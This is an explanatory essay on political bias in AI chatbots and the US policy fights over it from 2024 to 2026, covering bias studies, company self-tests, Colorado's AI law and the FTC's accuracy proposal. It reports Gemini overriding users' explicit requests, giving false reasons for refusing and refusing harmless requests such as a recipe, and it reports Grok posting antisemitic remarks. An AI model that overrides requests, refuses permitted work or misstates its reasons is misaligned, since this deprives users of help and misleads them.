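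A correction like this works when the unstated details could vary, as in a request for a person walking a dog. A request for a German soldier in 1943 mentions neither race nor sex, but history makes both fairly certain. A rule that only checks whether the prompt contains a word like "white" will add variety anyway. To avoid the error, the system has to distinguish requests for historically accurate pictures from requests for deliberate reimaginings.

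Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini for variety and that the tuning had ignored context, but Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. Outsiders inferred that Gemini rewrote users' prompts, and the inference was well-founded because the trick with the sign reportedly worked on Gemini too. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion piece in The New York Times, noted that Gemini turned down requests for images of groups specified as white but not of other races. Raghavan's explanation for the refusals, general over-caution, does not account for that difference.

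### From one product to a whole field

Many critics took the pictures as evidence of the beliefs behind the product. The Times piece said the text answers came from the AI's "underlying worldview". For example, Gemini would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family, and it declined on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras but treated cannibalism as morally complicated. In Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, Ben Thompson discussed the images and then Google's culture. Mind Matters (2024) quoted a former Google researcher who had told The Free Press that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Others blamed the field of AI ethics as a whole.

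The Gemini images alone don't establish that last step. Someone at Google did decide to tune the model to produce more diverse images, so the critics were right that the results weren't just an accident of the data. But nobody has shown that anyone wanted images of black Nazis, which helped no political cause. Albergotti himself thought that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong at a company that was rushing.

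Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's ethical AI team and was fired after the *Stochastic Parrots* dispute, answered the critics in *Time*. She wrote that ethics work begins by listing who will use a system and for what, including misuse, and then working through the likely errors in each case. Historical pictures were an obvious use to list, but Google had foreseen only the embarrassment of showing too many white people. She guessed that the employees best at this kind of analysis had too little power to affect the launch.

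Her method predated the Gemini images. In a 2019 paper on "model cards", she and her colleagues had asked developers to state what each model was and was not meant for. But her defence does not fully clear the field. She thought Google had largely got the correction for white over-representation right, and that goal came from the ethics community's own research. Google failed because it pursued the goal crudely. She also did not discuss the slanted text answers, which a better list of image requests would not have fixed.

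Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who worries chiefly about human extinction, criticised Google over AI safety. He thought it reasonable to correct an image model's default stereotypes, but objected that Gemini overrode users' explicit requests and gave them false reasons for refusing. He was alarmed that Google, a company known for its caution, had released one of the world's most advanced models when it was badly misaligned on simple requests, with no trickery by the user. He argued that either the team had failed to control its model, or it had wanted this behaviour, in which case knowing how to control a model was no protection against people who chose badly. He also feared that the public would come to associate every restriction on AI with "woke" nonsense and reject the ones that might prevent a catastrophe. He praised Google for shutting the feature down quickly.

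### Measuring the lean

Rozado's early quizzes had given shifting results. ChatGPT was rated an "establishment liberal" in early December 2022, moved towards the centre on three of four tests two weeks later, and leaned left on 14 of 15 in January, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*. He made the argument to policymakers in *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

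Rozado's later and much larger study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, for 2,640 tests in all. He asked every question in a new conversation, randomly varied the wording around it, and used a language model to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10 on each axis, the average chatbot scored −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, both on the left-liberal side. On ten of the tests, most of the chatbots scored left of centre on at least one axis. On the eleventh, the Nolan Test, they scored as centrists, which Rozado took as a reason to examine the tests themselves.

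Such tests make a chatbot pick from a fixed list of answers, and few people use chatbots that way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass without requiring them to choose an answer. Four models never picked one, and even the most compliant model did not pick one about a quarter of the time. Most of the replies that did not pick an answer stressed that an AI has no opinions, and many argued both sides.

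They then required two of the models to choose an answer and reworded the question. When GPT-3.5 was asked to "state" its opinion instead of how it "perceives" a proposition, its score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Such differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. When the two models wrote opinion pieces instead of giving multiple-choice answers, their positions reversed on about a third of the propositions, and most of the reversals on economic questions were to the right.

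Rozado accepted that forced choices are artificial, but he rejected the comparison with a spinning arrow because his results consistently leaned the same way. Repeated runs of the same test typically varied by only about 8 percent. Röttger's team found that both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording, which supports Rozado on the direction of the lean. Their results also show that precise scores, and rankings of chatbots based on them, mean little.

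Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI models instead of using quizzes. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to more than 10,000 people (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which respondents saw as neutral on average. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant and made people trust it more.

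A correct answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it, so perceived slant does not prove error. This is less of a problem here because the researchers chose questions that depend mainly on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. The lean is also hard to dismiss because people on the side it favours see it too.

### The companies test themselves

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own measurement of political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another model graded the answers for faults such as voicing personal opinions, leaving out one side or dismissing the user's view. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones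 did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show political bias, but the total includes non-political responses such as recipes and code, so the figure does not measure how often political answers are slanted.

Anthropic followed in November with a test that used pairs of opposed requests. One pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, asked the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and to argue that it weakens it. A model counts as even-handed if it handles both requests equally well. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Musk's Grok 4, 94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Claude graded the responses. According to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders differed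 most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed polite answers that had not done what the user asked.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that companies should not evaluate their own models, and reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt such ratings in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. The models they tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified far-left material 19.2 percent of the time but far-right material only 2 percent. Closed commercial models also scored as more culturally progressive than models with downloadable weights.

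Grok's measured political leaning varied with the method. It was nearly the most even-handed model in Anthropic's test, but Americans rated it the most left-leaning model in Hall's survey of late summer 2025. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reported results from two quizzes, in which Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but was an "establishment liberal" on Pew's. These results need not conflict, because a model can argue well for either side on request and still take one side when a user asks for its opinion.

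### Where the lean comes from

Developers first build a chatbot's base model by training it to predict the text in a huge collection of writing. They then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, and may add written instructions. A political lean could enter at any of these stages, whether or not anyone intended it.

The five base models Rozado tested scored near the political centre, which would suggest that the lean comes from later training, but their answers were so incoherent that he called the result inconclusive. He did show that later training can create a lean. He moved a version of GPT-3.5 to the right by training it on 6.8 million tokens (word fragments) of mostly conservative writing and sample answers, a tiny amount by the field's standards. He warned that none of this proves companies build in political views on purpose. Human raters may apply the norms of their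 own circle without thinking of them as political, and companies may train on text that ChatGPT wrote.

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that base models answered opinion polls most like moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated ones. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained scoring models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models also came to favour left-leaning statements. A developer trying only to make a model accurate may therefore also make it lean left, though it is unclear whether the supposedly factual training data were themselves slanted.

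Musk's own chatbot weakens the theory that companies deliberately made their chatbots lean left. When Grok first appeared in late 2023, users complained that it was woke too, and Musk blamed an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", The Decoder reported. If a company run by the best-known opponent of woke AI built a left-leaning chatbot, its rivals could have done so unintentionally. Deliberate policy does explain some refusals, since OpenAI openly restricted answers that it considered hateful. It can also make a chatbot lean right. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, scored at the conservative extreme on both of Brookings' quizzes, though it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and garbled some of its replies.

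### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. According to Brookings, the next day's version named low birth rates instead. About the same time, his company, xAI, added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

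On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. On 12 July it apologized and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok also reflected the tone of extremists' posts.

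Like Google, xAI had written a broad rule about a social value without allowing for the contexts in which it would apply. The episode weakens the idea that removing progressive guardrails makes a chatbot neutral. It does not discredit everyone who complains of left-wing bias, just as Gemini's pictures do not discredit everyone who studies discrimination.

### The complaint reaches Congress

Republicans in Congress took up the Gemini affair within weeks. A letter published by the office of Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy above ideology when training future models.

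In March 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Google's parent company, Alphabet, about how it had built Gemini and whether the Biden administration had influenced it. Government influence matters in American law because a private company may give its chatbot whatever politics it likes, but the First Amendment limits how far officials may press it to suppress lawful speech.

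In December 2024 the committee's staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which presented federal work on AI bias and misinformation as an attempt to control the output of AI systems. Much of its case concerned public government actions, such as funding research and obtaining voluntary safety commitments from companies. These actions show that officials wanted less biased AI, but not that they ordered any particular answer or were involved in Gemini's images.

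In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about AI since January 2020. Musk's xAI was not on the list. Four months later President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

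## 2025 and 2026: US federal policy against algorithmic-discrimination rules

The order against "woke AI" was one part of a wider reversal. The Biden administration had adopted much of what the AI ethics community asked for. Its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) listed protection from algorithmic discrimination among five principles for automated systems. Algorithmic discrimination is the legal term for unlawful differences in treatment or outcome that an automated system produces. Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) directed agencies to look for it in areas such as housing and public benefits, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. Companies that built "high-risk" systems, and businesses that used them to decide on jobs, loans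 or housing, would have to take reasonable care to prevent it.

### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI.

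Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, did more to weaken discrimination law, although it was not about AI. In it, Trump set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible, told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and asked the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose it. He argued that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will balance their workforces by race.

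Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But proving disparate impact requires records of how the software treated everyone else, and an applicant sees only their own rejection. Federal investigators can demand those records. If they don't investigate, many people with a good case will never learn that they have one.

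Agencies then began changing their rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under the federal law against credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its civil-rights regulations for organisations that receive its funding.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, but many companies use it as a checklist, and it lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy systems. Companies can still measure bias without those references, but they have one less official reason to do so.

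### Truth-seeking as a contract term

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day the plan came out. His first example was Gemini's historical pictures, although he did not name Gemini. The order covers only large language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two conditions, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

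In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget explained in memo M-26-04 how agencies should check this. A vendor must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model card or similar summary of the system. An agency that wants more detail can ask how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the violation, the order requires it to pay for removing its model.

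On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent the military's buyers three templates. Offices use one to record which disclosures they need for a purchase. Another lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory but buyers may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. They can also expect less information from a reseller than from the company that built the model.

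The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and asking a supplier how its product works is reasonable. The model card even came from the ethics community. The problem is the order's definition of DEI, which includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a neutral model should not incorporate. In repeated experiments, American employers have called back applicants with distinctively black names less often than applicants with identical CVs and white names. A model that reports this and calls it evidence of systemic racism could meet the order's first condition and fail the second. M-26-04 relies on documents and sets no pass mark for answers, so each agency will have to decide such cases for itself.

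### Colorado, xAI and the replacement law

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides them. The order singled out Colorado's act, which Trump said might force models to produce false results.

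Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before SB 24-205 took effect. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it was joining the case on xAI's side. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first federal attempt under the December order to strike down a state AI law. Colorado attorney general Phil Weiser and xAI agreed to a pause, which magistrate judge Cyrus Chung ordered on 27 April.

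Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it and which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes as having broad bipartisan support. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) shows how much changed:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
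|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Regular impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that software will help decide | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The new act covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The human reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and may not default to its answer. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the work.

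The act still addresses discrimination. Under section 6-1-1707, people can hold both the business that used a system and the company that built it liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and courts must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither company can sign away responsibility for its own discrimination, and meeting the act's other requirements is no defence. This may be the act's most important provision, because software vendors and their customers have tended to blame each other.

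Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days to request an injunction, and to amend its complaint if necessary, after the state adopts final rules under the old act or any successor, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the state cannot investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Together, these terms appear to extend the pause to SB 26-189. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as suspended, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could also delay the start date.

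Weiser scheduled a hearing on his draft rules for 26 October 2026, and under the act he must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, the day its duties begin. If he adopts them on the last day, xAI will have until 29 January to file. Businesses would then have to give people notices and explanations for weeks or months before anyone could penalise them for not doing so.

### Does preventing disparate impact require discrimination?

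The Justice Department argues that SB 24-205 violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It reasons that a company that must prevent unequal results, even unintended ones, will look at the race of the people its model selects and adjust the model until the gap narrows. In the department's view, the state thereby causes some people to be denied loans because of race that they would otherwise have got. The department also objects that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

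The Supreme Court has given this reasoning some support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional.

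But many remedies do not sort people by race. The fix for the hospital algorithm, for example, changed what it predicted and still applied one rule to every patient. A developer can also choose the least unequal of several equally accurate models before using any of them. Lawyers dispute whether choosing a model for that reason counts as disparate treatment, but unlike the firefighters, nobody loses a place they had already earned. The department has a stronger case against separate cut-offs for separate races, but SB 24-205 didn't require those. It required reasonable care only against unlawful disparities, so a business with a good reason for a disparity could keep its model.

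The exemption was the act's weakest point, though it was narrower than the department described. It protected the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Advertising a job to more women is different from hiring them over better-qualified men. Still, a law that forbids discrimination but allows some race-conscious methods because of their aim is open to constitutional challenge, especially since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

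SB 26-189 contains neither the duty nor the exemption. To keep making its argument, the department will have to challenge the older anti-discrimination laws that section 6-1-1707 refers to. That would be a much bigger case, because those laws apply to every employer and landlord, whether or not they use software.

xAI has a free-speech argument as well. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, xAI says that it trains its model to pursue what the company calls "objective truth" regardless of the political consequences, and Cato regards such training choices as protected expression. The replacement act removes much of the conflict here too. It exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and its terms of use forbid them. An ordinary conversation with Grok would therefore fall outside the act.

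### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a draft statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI (FTC 2026). They argue that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems will give the best answers they can, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as equity, deceives its customers in violation of section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the draft, a state law requiring such steering is no excuse, and the federal ban overrides state law where the two conflict (preemption).

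A company can avoid liability by truthfully telling users that its model puts other aims ahead of the ones they asked for or would expect, according to the FTC's summary, which Compliance Alliance reprinted in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Part of this is sensible as consumer protection. A user who asks for the best mortgage and gets the one whose lender paid the AI company has been cheated, and even the FTC's critics accept that it can act against hidden advertising. Secret political steering can also harm users. But the theory weakens its own case for preemption, because if a company can obey Colorado's law and satisfy the FTC by adding a disclosure, the two laws do not conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often sceptical of regulation, knows of no state AI law that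 would prevent a company from also satisfying the FTC. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC policy official, adds that a non-binding statement cannot preempt anything. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, had told the commission in March that nothing in the text of section 5 displaces state law.

The FTC's only named example is also out of date. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reports that the commission thinks Colorado's revised act raises the same problem as the original. But none of the new act's notice, correction or review duties requires a company to change what its model produces. The Cato Institute makes a similar mistake when it criticises SB 26-189 for its "disparate impact" standard, a phrase the act never uses. The older laws behind section 6-1-1707 may cover some disparate impacts, but any such coverage predates Colorado's first AI law.

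### Objections from free-market groups

Several organisations that dislike state AI regulation also opposed the FTC's plan. Cato agrees with the commission that laws like Colorado's burden speech, because they push developers to add caveats or withhold answers. But it objects to the FTC's remedy, which it says would make a federal agency the judge of truth. The FTC's precedents involve checkable claims, such as an untested promise that a product prevents disease, while the draft relies on slogans such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion". Cato also warns that a future commission could use the same power to punish a developer whose chatbot emphasises biological sex over gender identity.

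Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, also think that Colorado overstepped and that a patchwork of state rules will hurt smaller companies. They want Congress to write a national law. They argue that the FTC confuses a state imposing an ideology on software with a company choosing one, although the First Amendment restrains only the state. To enforce its policy, they say, the commission would have to check a model's answers against its maker's professed beliefs, which they liken to reviewing a video game's politics before its release.

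*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) gives the fullest version of the speech objection. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias have promised impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court held that government may not correct what it sees as bias in the mix of speech on private platforms. That case concerned posts by users, and courts have not settled how far the ruling protects chatbot output. However they rule, the FTC cannot judge whether an answer is slanted without first deciding what a fair answer would be.

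### Objections from civil-rights groups

AI companies can use free-speech arguments against both the FTC and Colorado, so civil-rights groups need different arguments. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations (2026) point out that the draft gives no example of a company deceiving a consumer by obeying a civil-rights or state AI law. They fear that companies will stop checking for discrimination rather than risk a federal case.

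The committee also separates AI that consumers use from AI that businesses use on them. The FTC's theory fits a person who asks a chatbot a question, but it fits badly when a landlord's software screens a tenant, who has asked the software nothing and may not know it exists. The committee imagines a screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar black ones. It argues that fixing this system could count as deception under the FTC's reasoning. That reading is a little unfair, because a landlord presumably wants good tenants of any race and would expect the repair. But the draft never explains which corrections a customer would find "unexpected", and a cautious company might leave the fault uncorrected.

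### Accuracy as the government's premise

Both federal arguments rest on the belief that correcting bias makes AI less accurate. Brett Shumate, who leads the Justice Department's civil division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". This conflates factual claims with forecasts. A chatbot's claim that the founding fathers included black women can be checked and is false. A credit score is a forecast, so one person's score is neither true nor false when a lender uses it. The accuracy of such scores can only be judged over many borrowers, and depends on what the designers chose to predict.

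The research supports the government's position on forecasts only in some cases. The study of Broward County's defendants found a real tradeoff, but the studies of hospitals and public services found little or none. The Lawyers' Committee exaggerates in the other direction when it says that such systems cannot reliably forecast human behaviour. COMPAS's forecasts were mediocre but well above chance. For chatbots, the government's best evidence is Gemini, which produced false pictures because of a correction for bias that no law had required.

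At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

### Federal action on frontier risk

Meanwhile, the administration took up dangers that other critics of the ethics community had stressed. In the AI Action Plan, it told NIST to delete references to DEI but also called for government experts to test the most advanced models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026, according to the Cato Institute, officials blocked the use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over security and safety concerns, and the company re-released it with stronger filters that pass some questions to less capable models.

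Cato cites the episode against the FTC, arguing that a safety measure adopted under government pressure could count as deception. A user who wants the best available answer but gets a weaker model's answer has been steered away from that goal. Anthropic could avoid the charge by telling users about the switch, since the FTC objects only to hidden steering. But Colorado's businesses could also disclose their steering, and the administration has not accepted that as a reason to leave the state's law alone.
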